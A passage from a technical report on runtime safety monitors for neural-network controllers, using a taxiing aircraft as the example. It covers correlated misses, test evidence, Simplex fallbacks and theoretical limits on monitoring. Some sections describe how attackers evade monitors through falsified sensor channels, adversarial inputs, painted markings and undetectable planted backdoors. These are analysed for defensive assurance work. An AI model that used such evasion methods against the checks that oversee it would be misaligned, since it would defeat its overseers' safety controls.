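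| Monitors | Failures missed, if misses were independent | Failures missed, with 20% hard | Good runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.6% | 23% |

The second monitor halves the misses instead of dividing them by ten, and almost doubles the false alarms. If all the monitors missed the same 10% of failures, further monitors would add only false alarms.

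Engineers usually have a fixed limit on false alarms, which reduces the gain further. To keep the total false alarm rate at 5% with two monitors, they have to raise both thresholds until each monitor stops only about 2.5% of good runs. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, each monitor then misses about 17% of failures instead of 10%. Even with independent misses, the pair would miss 2.7% of failures instead of 1%.

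Weak monitors can miss errors almost independently of each other. The three monitors in the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues together missed 52% of the network's errors, close to the 49% expected if their misses were independent, which is the product of their separate miss rates. But two of the three were hardly better than random alarms.

Requiring several monitors to agree before the aircraft stops reduces false alarms but can increase misses. Eckhardt and Lee show that adding voters makes a majority vote worse on any input where more than half of the possible voters fail. If each monitor misses a side-strip failure with probability 0.6, a majority vote of three misses it with probability 0.65, and a majority vote of five with probability 0.68. If any single alarm is enough to stop the aircraft, adding a monitor can't increase misses.

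An older experiment suggests how much a real check might add. A recovery block runs one program, tests whether the result is acceptable, and switches to a second program if it isn't. Littlewood and colleagues cite a 1985 study with professional programmers in which this arrangement prevented about 70% of the first program's failures, a useful improvement by a factor of about three.

### Monitoring the monitor

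Engineers who doubt a monitor may add another one to judge when the first can be trusted. For example, an OOD detector could raise an alarm when the camera image is unlike the monitor's own training data. The rule for undetected failures then has one more factor:

$$P(\text{undetected}) = P(C)\,P(M_1 \mid C)\,P(M_2 \mid C, M_1)$$

Here $C$ means that the controller is wrong, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ mean that the first and second monitors miss the failure. The second monitor helps only when the first misses a failure, and those failures are likely to be harder to detect. Its catch rate on ordinary failures is a poor guide to how often it will catch these. Someone could then ask for a third monitor to check the second, for the same reason.

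Each layer also needs more data than the one before. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses less than 10% of failures, engineers need to see it catch 29 independent failures without missing any. If the controller fails once in 1,000 runs, they can expect this to take 29,000 runs. Testing the second monitor the same way requires 29 failures that the first one missed. If the first misses 10%, that takes 290,000 runs. At the same miss rate, a third monitor would take 2.9 million. Adding learned monitors therefore doesn't end the regress, but a component that engineers can trust for another reason, such as a proof, could end it, as could direct measurements of the whole system.

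### How much evidence would be enough?

Suppose an airport wants to be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures. If the true miss rate were 1%, the monitor would catch $n$ independent failures in a row with probability $0.99^n$. This falls below 5% when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1$$

so engineers need 299 failures without a miss. A single miss raises the number to 473. At one failure per 1,000 runs, 299 failures take about 299,000 runs. If each run lasts ten minutes, that is almost six years of continuous taxiing.

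Engineers could instead test the controller and monitor as one system. A failure rate of one in 1,000 and a miss rate of 1% together mean one undetected failure in 100,000 runs. Showing this directly, with the same confidence, would take about 300,000 runs without an undetected failure. Measuring the two rates separately therefore saves almost no runs, unless engineers can produce realistic failures on purpose.

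If tests show that each of two monitors misses fewer than 1% of failures, we know only that the pair also misses fewer than 1%, which was already true of either monitor alone. If we also assume that their misses are independent, we can multiply the two rates to get less than 0.01% for the pair. Testing the 0.01% claim directly would take about 30,000 failures, or 30 million runs.

Dependence between two monitors is easiest to measure when each misses a fair number of failures. If each misses 10% of 299 failures, or about 30, independent monitors would miss about three of the same ones. Finding 15 joint misses would clearly show that the monitors share a weakness. If each misses only 1%, the expected number of joint misses for independent monitors is 0.03, so finding none would be almost no evidence about whether they are dependent.

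Engineers can get a better estimate by testing each kind of failure separately. Suppose 80% of failures happen in snow, where each monitor misses 5%, and 20% involve side strips, where one misses 60% and the other 50% (illustrative figures). Their overall miss rates are 16% and 14%, and the product is 2.2%. Multiplying within each kind of failure and then averaging gives

$$0.8 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 6.2\%$$

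This figure includes the dependence caused by side strips being harder than snow, but not differences among side strips, so the true figure is probably higher.

Engineers can test the whole system if the target is modest. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, and they report that the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor completed such a test. For critical functions in airliners, the limit is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic, 95% confidence would take three billion failure-free hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at this level either, so engineers can't rely on that assumption to avoid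 the testing.

### Common causes in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, including one for an autonomous system with a learned component and a safety monitor. The monitor consists of three guards, one each for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. The template has a separate claim to justify how the guards combine, so evidence that each guard works is not enough on its own.

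The templates also list "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a recorded run in which every guard missed the same failure. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false. A possible common cause of missed failures is an undercutting defeater. For example, if a safety case rests on the claim that a camera monitor and a GPS monitor together miss very few failures, their dependence on the same airport map is a reason to doubt that claim, even if no accident has happened. Engineers could address this doubt by testing both monitors with an outdated map and counting the failures that both miss.

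Littlewood and colleagues describe a similar requirement in aviation guidelines from 1992. A manufacturer may offer different software versions as an alternative to some standard assurance practices, but it must demonstrate the specific benefit it claims.

It is doubtful that anyone can demonstrate such a benefit for learned components. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that existing methods can't provide provable guarantees for these systems. Engineers can sometimes argue that a conventional program, which has a specification, may contain no faults. Bensalem and colleagues think a learned model is unlikely to be free of faults, because its failures are too easy to find. Formal verification, which proves properties mathematically, is also hard to scale to modern networks.

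They propose to aim for statistical guarantees instead, by analysing both the whole system and the learned components within it. They measure a network's failure rate by weighting each error by how often the input occurs in use:

$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \ne f(x)\}\, O_p(x)$$

where $N(x)$ is the network's answer, $f(x)$ the correct one, and $O_p(x)$ the probability of meeting input $x$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the network is wrong and 0 otherwise. They want guarantees about components to carry over to the system, and the rule for undetected failures shows what this requires. Bounds on $G$ for the controller and on the average miss rate of the monitor aren't enough. The sum has to count the inputs on which the controller is wrong and the monitor also misses.

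Bensalem and colleagues claim that no existing method has a provable guarantee. This is too broad if it includes guarantees that depend on assumptions, such as those of the calibrated thresholds described earlier. But those guarantees depend on conditions staying the same, so the claim seems right for a vehicle that will meet new conditions.

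## Are there failures that no monitor could detect?

Yes, if the sensors record the same thing in a safe situation and a dangerous one, no monitor that depends on them can tell the two apart, however much data and computing power it has. Two other theoretical limits depend on assumptions that many ordinary failures don't meet. One applies to monitors that must recognise unusual inputs without any examples of them, and the other applies when an attacker chooses the input.

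### Two situations with the same measurements

Suppose the aircraft taxies at night with a light that reaches 3 metres to either side and 10 metres ahead (the figures are illustrative). In the safe situation, the aircraft follows the centreline, with 10 metres of pavement on each side. In the dangerous one, it follows a painted strip of the same width and colour, 6 metres to the right of the centreline. Fifty metres further on, the pavement abruptly narrows and the strip runs off the edge. Until then the edge is 4 metres from the strip, just outside the light, so the camera takes the same pictures in both situations.

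Let $y$ be everything the monitor has measured up to the last moment when braking could still prevent the accident, and let $a(y)$ be the probability that it has raised an alarm by then. For most monitors $a(y)$ is either 0 or 1, but the argument also covers monitors with a random element. Because $y$ is the same in both situations,

$$P(\text{false alarm} \mid \text{safe}) + P(\text{miss} \mid \text{dangerous}) = a(y) + \big(1 - a(y)\big) = 1$$

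A monitor therefore stops the safe case as often as it catches the dangerous one. A monitor with its own access to the image can recover a distinction that the network's layers discard, but here the image never contained the distinction.

The proof depends on when the measurements start to differ. An aircraft that travels at 5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 12.5 metres to stop. The light shows the narrowing only 10 metres ahead, so the pictures start to differ 2.5 metres too late. At 4 metres per second the aircraft stops within 8 metres, and a monitor could prevent the accident with the same camera and light. A GPS receiver would distinguish the two situations much earlier, because the positions are 6 metres apart. Whether a failure is undetectable depends on the sensors, the speed and the fallback, all of which engineers can change.

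Measurements from real situations are rarely identical, but they can be similar enough to cause errors, as they were for Gupta and colleagues' monitor near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions. If engineers can't add a sensor or slow the aircraft down, they have to decide which error to accept. If only one in 10,000 such recordings came from the strip, stopping on all of them would halt 9,999 on-course aircraft for each one saved.

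### When some of the measurements are false

A sensor that separates the two situations doesn't help if its reading is false and nobody can tell. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, works out how many false measurements a monitor can tolerate. The paper, a single-author preprint, is about mobile phone networks where a learned controller shifts traffic between cells and a monitor can switch to a verified fallback. Some of the monitor's measurements come from phones, which an attacker can own cheaply.

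For example, suppose the taxiing aircraft has two position sensors and an attacker controls one, but the monitor has no information about which. If the sensors read 0 and 6 metres from the centreline, either the aircraft is on the centreline and the second reading is false, or it is 6 metres off and the first is false. Both explanations involve exactly one false sensor, so the readings don't favour either. With a third sensor that the attacker doesn't control, two sensors would agree on the correct position, and the monitor could use the majority reading.

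In general, a monitor can withstand $q$ corrupted channels if the system's state can still be determined after removing any $2q$ channels. The number doubles because, if only $2q$ channels distinguish two states, an attacker can corrupt $q$ of them to match the wrong state, and the $q$ uncorrupted ones then look like the channels under attack.

Al-Eryani proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a linear model without measurement noise, and for monitors that don't intervene until the system has left a set of acceptable states. The proof of necessity, which also holds with noise, constructs a safe course and a dangerous one that produce identical measurements. It assumes that the controller can steer the system along the dangerous course. One simulated network had too few actuators for this, so the attack had no effect.

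A monitor that violates the condition can still prevent accidents if it stops often enough. The table shows a simulated attack that corrupts two of the eight channels in a ring of six cells, one more than the condition allows. A cell is overloaded when its load differs from the target by 1 or more.

| What the monitor does | Largest deviation | Fallback starts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the explanation that suits the attacker | 52.9 | Never |
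| Fits one estimate to all the measurements | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Stops as soon as the explanations conflict | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Stops when the worst explanation nears the limit | 0.58 | Step 13 |

Three of the four rules kept the network safe. But a healthy network could have produced the same measurements, and each of the three would have interrupted it at the same step as it did this one. The last rule stopped the network eight steps later than the rule that stops at any conflict, because it ignores conflicts that don't matter for safety. The rule that fits one estimate stopped it one step later still, but it underestimates the true deviation and lacks the last rule's proof of safety. An attacker willing to push the system towards the limit can still trigger the fallback at will, which on a taxiway means halting aircraft.

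The rule also needs an up-to-date estimate of the state. When the monitor applied the rule to the state at the start of its observation window, the fallback began at step 18, two steps after the overload.

The condition becomes easier to meet because a monitor doesn't need the whole state. A monitor that keeps an aircraft from running off the side of a straight taxiway needs the cross-track error and the heading, but not the distance travelled, so an attacker who falsifies only that distance does no harm. In the simulated ring, a monitor tolerated one corrupted channel when it had to protect every cell, two when it had to protect a single cell, and three when it only had to limit the total load. The gain depends on the layout, though, and there was no gain in networks arranged as a one-way chain.

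Trusted measurements helped more. With three counters inside the base stations, which phones can't falsify, the monitor could work out the state of the ring from these alone, so it could tolerate false data from all six phone-based channels. With two trusted counters, it could tolerate false data from only one. For the aircraft, this suggests working on one position source that an attacker can't reach before adding several vulnerable ones.

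These numbers come from small simulations of a simplified network, and the attack requires an accurate model of that network. When the attacker's model was off by 1%, the attack left traces above the assumed noise level in 92% of random trials. The general rule is more credible than the numbers because it extends established results on working out a system's state from partly corrupted sensors.

### Not knowing which unusual inputs will come

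Even accurate and informative measurements may not reveal a failure if engineers don't know what to look for. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when a detector trained only on familiar data can learn to recognise unusual inputs. They call the task learnable if some training method, given enough familiar data, can get as close as desired to the performance of the best available detector. The method has to do this for every combination of familiar and unusual inputs under consideration, whatever share of the inputs is unusual.

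Reliably separating familiar inputs from unusual ones is provably impossible in general when the two overlap. Suppose each image is a single number, with familiar images spread evenly from 0 to 6 and unusual ones from 4 to 10. An image at 5 could be either. A detector that accepts everything up to 6 raises no false alarms but misses a third of the unusual images. One that rejects everything above 4 catches every unusual image but also rejects a third of the familiar ones.

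If 10% of images are unusual, the lenient detector is wrong on 3.3% of all images and the strict one on 30%. If 90% are unusual, the figures are reversed. Training uses the same familiar data in both cases, so it produces the same detector, which can't be the best one for both.

Fang and colleagues turn this into a condition that any learnable case must meet:

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

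Here $\alpha$ is the share of unusual inputs, $R^{\text{in}}$ is a detector's error rate on familiar inputs, $R^{\text{out}}$ is its error rate on unusual ones, and $R^{\alpha}$ is its error rate on the mixture. $\inf_h$ is the lowest rate that any detector $h$ in the chosen class can reach. Under this condition, one detector must be able to do as well on the mixture as two specialised detectors would do, each on its own part. In the example, the right-hand side is zero because the lenient detector makes no errors on familiar images and the strict one makes none on unusual images. The left-hand side is 3.3% when a tenth of the images are unusual.

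Choosing a threshold is only part of the difficulty in this example. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove similar results for detectors judged by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold or on the share of unusual inputs. An image at 5 should get a higher anomaly score than one at 1 if the unusual images lie between 4 and 10, but a lower score if they lie between −4 and 2. Familiar data alone don't determine which order is right.

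### Conditions that make learning possible

A detector can fail even when familiar and unusual inputs never overlap. Suppose there are a million possible pictures, and only one is unusual. If a detector trained on 1,000 familiar pictures passes only those, it rejects at least 99.9% of the familiar ones. If it also passes every picture it hasn't seen, it passes the unusual one. Engineers could solve this by training on all the familiar pictures. For common types of network, Fang and colleagues find that a detector can learn to distinguish familiar from unusual inputs that don't overlap exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.

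A digital camera meets that condition only technically. Each image consists of 216,000 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images has about 520,000 digits.

Garov and Chaudhuri looked for more useful conditions in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025). They also disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper that the task is learnable if a sufficiently simple class contains an error-free detector. The table shows their main results. "Learnable" means that a training method eventually reaches any desired accuracy, and the last column shows whether engineers can know in advance how much data will be enough.

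| What engineers can assume | Learnable? | Amount of data known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unusual inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie within a known range |
| They don't overlap, and one kind has a smoothly varying density | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie within a known range |

The gap in the second row makes a simple detector possible. The detector accepts any input within a distance $\tau$ of a training image and rejects everything else. If every unusual input is more than $\tau$ from every familiar one, no input within $\tau$ of a training image is unusual, so the detector never misses an unusual input. Its false alarms become rarer as training images fill the familiar region.

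On a taxiway, engineers would first have to find a distance measure with such a gap. Pixel differences won't work, because dirt on the centreline can change an image as little as a slight change in light does. Engineers would also need a lot of data to fill the familiar region. Suppose familiar scenes vary in ten independent ways, such as the sun's height and the wear of the paint, and each needs ten steps to leave no hole larger than $\tau$. That would require ten billion images, or almost thirteen years of taxiing at 25 images a second. These figures are illustrative, and a good set of features could reduce them greatly.

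Fang and colleagues also give a condition closer to how engineers work. If the familiar data come from one of a limited number of known sources, the task is learnable exactly when a single detector is close to the best possible against every kind of unusual input on a given list. A list of snow and dirt might satisfy this, because a detector that checks whether the centreline is visible would handle both, but an unlimited list would not.

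All of these results concern unusual inputs, some of which the network may handle correctly. The impossibility proofs therefore count a detector as mistaken when it accepts an unusual input, even if that input causes no failure. The proofs are still a good reason to distrust a claim that a detector trained only on normal data will recognise any new input.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker who can alter the image looks for changes that the monitor misses. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting such a change is closely related to giving the right answer despite it, although detection seems easier.

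Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image $x$ at distance $e$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within $e$ of $x$. He converts any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust to changes of up to $e/2$.

Suppose the classifier receives $\hat{x}$, which an attacker has moved by at most $e/2$ from the original. The classifier runs the detector on $\hat{x}$ and uses the answer if there is one. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all images within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ until it finds one, $x'$, that the detector accepts, and gives the detector's answer for $x'$. The search always succeeds, because the original image is within range and the detector accepts it. Whichever image it finds,

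$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{e}{2} + \frac{e}{2} = e$$

where $d$ is the distance between two images. So $x'$ is within $e$ of the original, where every answer the detector accepts is correct. The same argument would work for the taxiing network if engineers counted an estimate as correct when it was within, say, half a metre of the true position.

The classifier is far too slow to run, because the search covers an enormous number of images and the detector is usually a neural network with no structure that would shorten the search. The conversion also works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at $e/2$ into a slow detector that is robust at $e$. Neither result shows that robust detection is impossible. People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, so robust classification is presumably possible.

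Tramèr uses the result mainly to check other researchers' claims. He reviewed 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 implied a slow classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% at a certain distance. That implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at half the distance, where the best known classifier reached 30%.

A breakthrough in classification was possible but unlikely, partly because the evidence suggested that a shortage of data limited robustness more than a shortage of computing power did. A simpler explanation for the detectors' reported success is that most researchers had tested them only on a fixed set of attacks, not on attacks designed to evade them. Stronger attacks later defeated many of the detectors. In one case, the attacker was allowed to change an image by more than the average distance between a handwritten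 digit and the nearest image of a different digit, and so could have replaced one digit with another.

Methods with a mathematical proof of robustness fit the theory much better. One certified classifier was provably right on 39% of CIFAR10 pictures when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 levels out of 255. A certified detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8 levels, close to the 39% that the factor of two predicts. The comparisons use the best classifiers of about 2021, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date, but the proof of the factor of two still applies to any new detector.

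The proof doesn't cover every attack. Someone who paints a false centreline or sticks a patch on the pavement changes one connected area completely and leaves the rest alone. Researchers usually measure such a change by the area's size. Two small patches in opposite corners don't combine into one small patch, so this measure doesn't satisfy the inequality that the proof needs. For a taxiing aircraft, paint is probably a more realistic threat than tiny changes to every pixel.

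An attacker may also tamper with the network before anyone uses it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant faults that no efficient test can detect.

### Monitors for a limited class of failures

None of these results rules out a useful monitor for natural failures that engineers can describe in advance, such as snow, dirt or wear hiding the centreline for at least a second. The camera image changes when the line is hidden, so the measurements distinguish these cases from normal taxiing in daylight. These failures aren't chosen to evade the monitor, as an attacker's inputs would be. Engineers can also stage them, so the monitor can learn from examples of failure as well as normal data.

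Experiments can then bound how often a monitor misses this class of failure, if the staged failures are representative. The bound wouldn't cover the painted strip at night or markings painted by an attacker.

Engineers can also look for undetectable failures before they train anything. A simulator records the aircraft's true position, so they can search for pairs of recordings in which the measurements are nearly the same but one aircraft stays on the pavement and the other leaves it. Each pair is a reason to add a sensor, use a brighter light or lower the speed, since no amount of training would teach a monitor to tell the two apart. Finding no such pairs is weaker evidence, because the search covers only the situations that someone thought to simulate.

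## Can a simple, verified check take the place of a learned monitor?

A simple check can replace a learned monitor if engineers can define the danger in terms of position and speed and measure both reliably. The check then only has to calculate whether the aircraft can still stop in time, not whether the network read the image correctly. That calculation takes a few lines of code, and engineers can prove it correct. But on a taxiway the position may come from a learned network, and then an error in the network's estimate can make the check wrong.

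### An untrusted controller with a trusted fallback

The usual design for such a check is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes its three parts. An advanced controller steers in normal operation, and nobody has to verify it. A simpler baseline controller is the fallback. A decision module, called the supervisor in this report, tracks the system's state and switches to the fallback when danger is close. Engineers certify the fallback and the decision module before the system goes into use.

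The difficulty is deciding when to switch. The safe set contains every state that currently meets the safety requirements. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. An aircraft rolling at full speed one metre before a stop line is still in the safe set but has already left the recoverable set.

Suppose the supervisor makes a decision every $s$ seconds. Under the rule Phan and colleagues state, the controller may continue only if every state the system could reach within the next $s$ seconds is safe, and every state it could reach at the end of that time is recoverable. Otherwise the fallback takes over. The rule accounts for any command the controller might give, so it works equally well for a network that is badly wrong, newly retrained or damaged by a flipped bit.

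The fallback must be able to do what the rule assumes. Phan and colleagues give the example of a ground rover that must never run out of power. When the battery runs low, the rover returns to the last charging station. It has enough power only if the trip back takes no more energy than the trip out, and the ordinary navigation software doesn't ensure that. So when the mission planner switches to its fallback, the navigation software has to switch to its own.

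### Braking before a stop line

Suppose the taxiing aircraft approaches a line that it must not cross. Let $d$ be its distance from the line and $v$ its speed. The safe set is $d \ge 0$. If the fallback brakes at $b$ metres per second squared, it needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, so the recoverable set is

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 5 metres per second, with $b = 1$, the boundary is 12.5 metres before the line. But the supervisor can't wait until the aircraft is there, because some time $\tau$ passes between the measurement and the moment the brakes take hold. In the worst case, the controller spends that time accelerating at its maximum rate $a$. The supervisor must therefore switch when the distance falls to

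$$d_{\text{switch}} = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

The first two terms are the distance covered during the delay, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed. The table uses $a = 0.5$ (all figures are illustrative).

| Delay | Switching distance at 5 m/s | Switching distance at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 m | 4.5 m |
| 0.04 s (one image) | 12.8 m | 4.7 m |
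| 1 s | 20.4 m | 9.4 m |
| 2 s | 29.0 m | 15.0 m |

A delay of one second adds almost 8 metres to the margin at the higher speed. A monitor that adds up scores over many images to reduce false alarms, as CUSUM does, can easily take that long. The larger margin also reduces availability. A good controller that brakes gently, at 0.8 metres per second squared, would start braking 15.6 metres before the line. A supervisor with a delay of 0.04 seconds wouldn't interfere until the aircraft had almost stopped, but one with a delay of one second would take over before the controller had begun to brake, on every approach.

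*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) treats delay in terms of how many wrong readings a car can tolerate. In the safest group of states, the monitor can misjudge the distance to other traffic for two cycles in a row before the car breaks the required distance. In the next group it can be wrong for one cycle, and in the group closest to danger it must be right every time. If the monitor takes a reading only every fourth cycle, it may miss the change from one group to the next and switch too late. Engineers have to choose a cycle short enough for every speed and acceleration in the operational design domain, which makes the calculation harder than for one aircraft at one speed.

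### Checking the fallback's plan during the run

Braking to a stop is easy to analyse. For many other fallbacks, such as one that steers an aircraft around traffic, no general method gives the recoverable set. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the problem by checking one plan at a time while the system runs. Neither the controller nor the fallback needs to be verified. Each step goes as follows:

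1. The controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback proposes a plan that begins with this command and ends in a condition that can safely last forever, such as standing still.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the system stays safe throughout, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command of the last plan it accepted.

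For the taxiing aircraft, a plan could be "steer as the controller wants for 0.04 seconds, then brake to a stop".

If the module starts with a safe plan, it always has one, whatever the controller and the fallback propose. At each step it either switches to a new plan that it has checked or follows the old plan one step further, and the remainder of a safe plan is still safe. This proof assumes that the module's estimate of the current state is correct and that its model predicts the motion correctly. If there is wind or sensor noise, the module has to check every state that these could lead to.

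Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s that start evenly spaced on a circle and fly straight towards the opposite side, so they would all meet in the middle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose original look-up table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers of ACAS Xu had mostly analysed encounters between two aircraft. The results table compares the smallest distance between any two aircraft when the networks gave the avoidance commands directly and when Black-Box Simplex checked their plans. The module required aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart, three times the usual limit for a near collision.

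| Aircraft | Networks alone | With Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the aircraft took much longer detours when the networks ran alone. With the check, the aircraft stayed closer to their intended paths because the check intervened only when a plan would have broken the limit.

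The figure for fifteen aircraft is only half a foot above the limit. The margin can be this small because the simulation gave the module every aircraft's exact position and an exact model of how it flies. In practice, the module would need to allow for errors in both. Mehmood and colleagues did this in a separate test with seven simulated robots, and the extra calculation took about two milliseconds.

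The F-16 calculation takes much more computing time. On a laptop, the simulation of one aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time. If a single processor simulated fifteen aircraft in turn, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions. Running out of time wouldn't make the aircraft unsafe, because they would follow the stored plan, but that plan is at first to fly in circles, so they might never get across.

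### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Another advantage of a short check over a learned monitor concerns the evidence engineers need. Because a controller and its monitor can fail together, engineers can't simply multiply the controller's failure rate by the monitor's average miss rate. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that they can use a different product when the second component is so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that it may contain no faults.

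Call the monitor and its fallback perfect if they will never fail in operation, however long they are in use. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the controller fails on a random run, and $q_B$ the probability that the monitor and fallback are not perfect. If they are perfect, no failure of the controller leads to an accident. If they are imperfect, assume the worst, which is that they fail whenever the controller does. Then

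$$P(\text{accident}) \le p_A \times q_B$$

The two probabilities can be multiplied because $q_B$ is the chance that the check contains a fault, and whether it does is the same on a snowy run as on a clear one. A miss rate can't safely be used this way, because it varies with the input and may be highest where the controller is also weak. If the controller fails once in 1,000 runs and the chance of a fault in the braking check is 1 in 100 (illustrative figures), the risk is at most one accident in 100,000 runs.

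Littlewood and Rushby begin with systems in which either component can bring the system to a safe state on its own. This assumption fits an aircraft on a taxiway, where the fallback can brake whatever the controller is doing, better than one about to touch down. The bound also covers only missed failures, so a perfect monitor may still stop many aircraft needlessly if its margin is too large.

The two probabilities are hard to estimate, and an assessor's uncertainties about them may be correlated. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address this problem in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Suppose an assessor can't tell whether the taxiing task is easy or hard and considers both equally likely. If it is easy, $p_A$ is 0.0001 and $q_B$ is 0.001. If it is hard, both are nineteen times as large. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of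 the products is 1.8 in 100,000, while the product of the averages is 1 in 100,000. The bound still holds for the true values, but multiplying two best guesses can give a figure that is too low.

Estimating $q_B$ is the harder problem. No number of successful tests can prove that a program is perfect. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. As with miss rates, 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 such systems has a fault would require 299 comparable systems without a fault, and few manufacturers have built that many. Even a system that has never failed may contain a fault that nobody has triggered.

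A proof can support a high estimate of the chance that a check is perfect, but it covers only what engineers wrote in the specification. The argument is most convincing for something like the braking formula and less so for a program that simulates fifteen aircraft. It is of little use for a learned monitor, because a learned monitor's failures are too easy to find. Bensalem and colleagues argue this about learned models in general.

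### Where the position comes from

The braking check needs the distance $d$ and the speed $v$. Wheel sensors can measure the speed, but the distance has to come from GPS and a map, from a beacon, or from a network that recognises the line. If it comes from the controller's own camera network, even a perfectly programmed check can let the aircraft cross the line, because any error in the network's output makes the distance wrong.

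In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) keep Simplex as the layer that protects the system while it runs. They also warn that perception errors carry over into the description of the world that the checks rely on. They recommend that a perception component report "unknown" when it isn't sure, so that later components don't treat a guess as a fact, but this recommendation doesn't help with silent failures.

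ASTM F3269, the aviation standard for run-time assurance systems, covers methods to "safely bound" the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. It sets out the parts of a run-time assurance system, including a safety monitor, a switch and recovery functions, and requires engineers to determine the boundaries within which the aircraft must stay. The 2021 edition requires these parts to meet the level of design assurance set by a safety assessment. The complex function, such as a neural network, doesn't have to meet that level if the other parts contain its failures.

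Cofer's team used the 2017 edition for the taxiing aircraft's supervisor. *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the supervisor monitored the aircraft's position relative to the runway and how far the network had departed from its training data. The position monitor is a written rule of the kind described here. The second is an OOD monitor and shares the weaknesses of all such monitors.

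If engineers know how large the measurement errors can be, the check can account for them. Lan and colleagues' method calculates an upper and a lower limit for each part of the system's state from noisy measurements, a model of the system, and fixed limits on the noise and outside disturbances. The monitor classifies the state as safe only if the whole range between the calculated limits is safe. Otherwise the state may be unsafe, or the range may be too wide to tell. In the braking example, an uncertainty of 3 metres in the distance adds 3 metres to the margin.

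Lan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cruise control. A manufacturer can often state the largest error a distance sensor will make, but nobody can do this for a camera network, because its error on a painted side strip may be as large as the distance between the strip and the centreline. Sinha and colleagues' braking system still needs a learned monitor for the same reason.

### Risk bounds for imperfect monitors

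Engineers can measure an imperfect monitor's errors and calculate the remaining risk. Al-Eryani describes one such calculation from Kaczmarek's *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops* (2026). Kaczmarek treats the monitor as a sensor with a measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and distribution of delays, and derives a limit on the probability of failure over a fixed period.

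A simple calculation shows why the delay matters as well as the misses. Suppose the controller heads for danger on a share $\pi$ of runs, the monitor misses a share $m$ of these, and a share $l$ of its alarms come too late for the fallback. Over $n$ runs,

$$P(\text{accident}) \le n\pi\,\big(m + (1-m)\,l\big)$$

With illustrative values of $\pi = 0.001$, $m = 0.05$ and $l = 0.02$, the limit for 1,000 runs is 6.9%. A larger braking margin reduces $l$ but doesn't change $m$.

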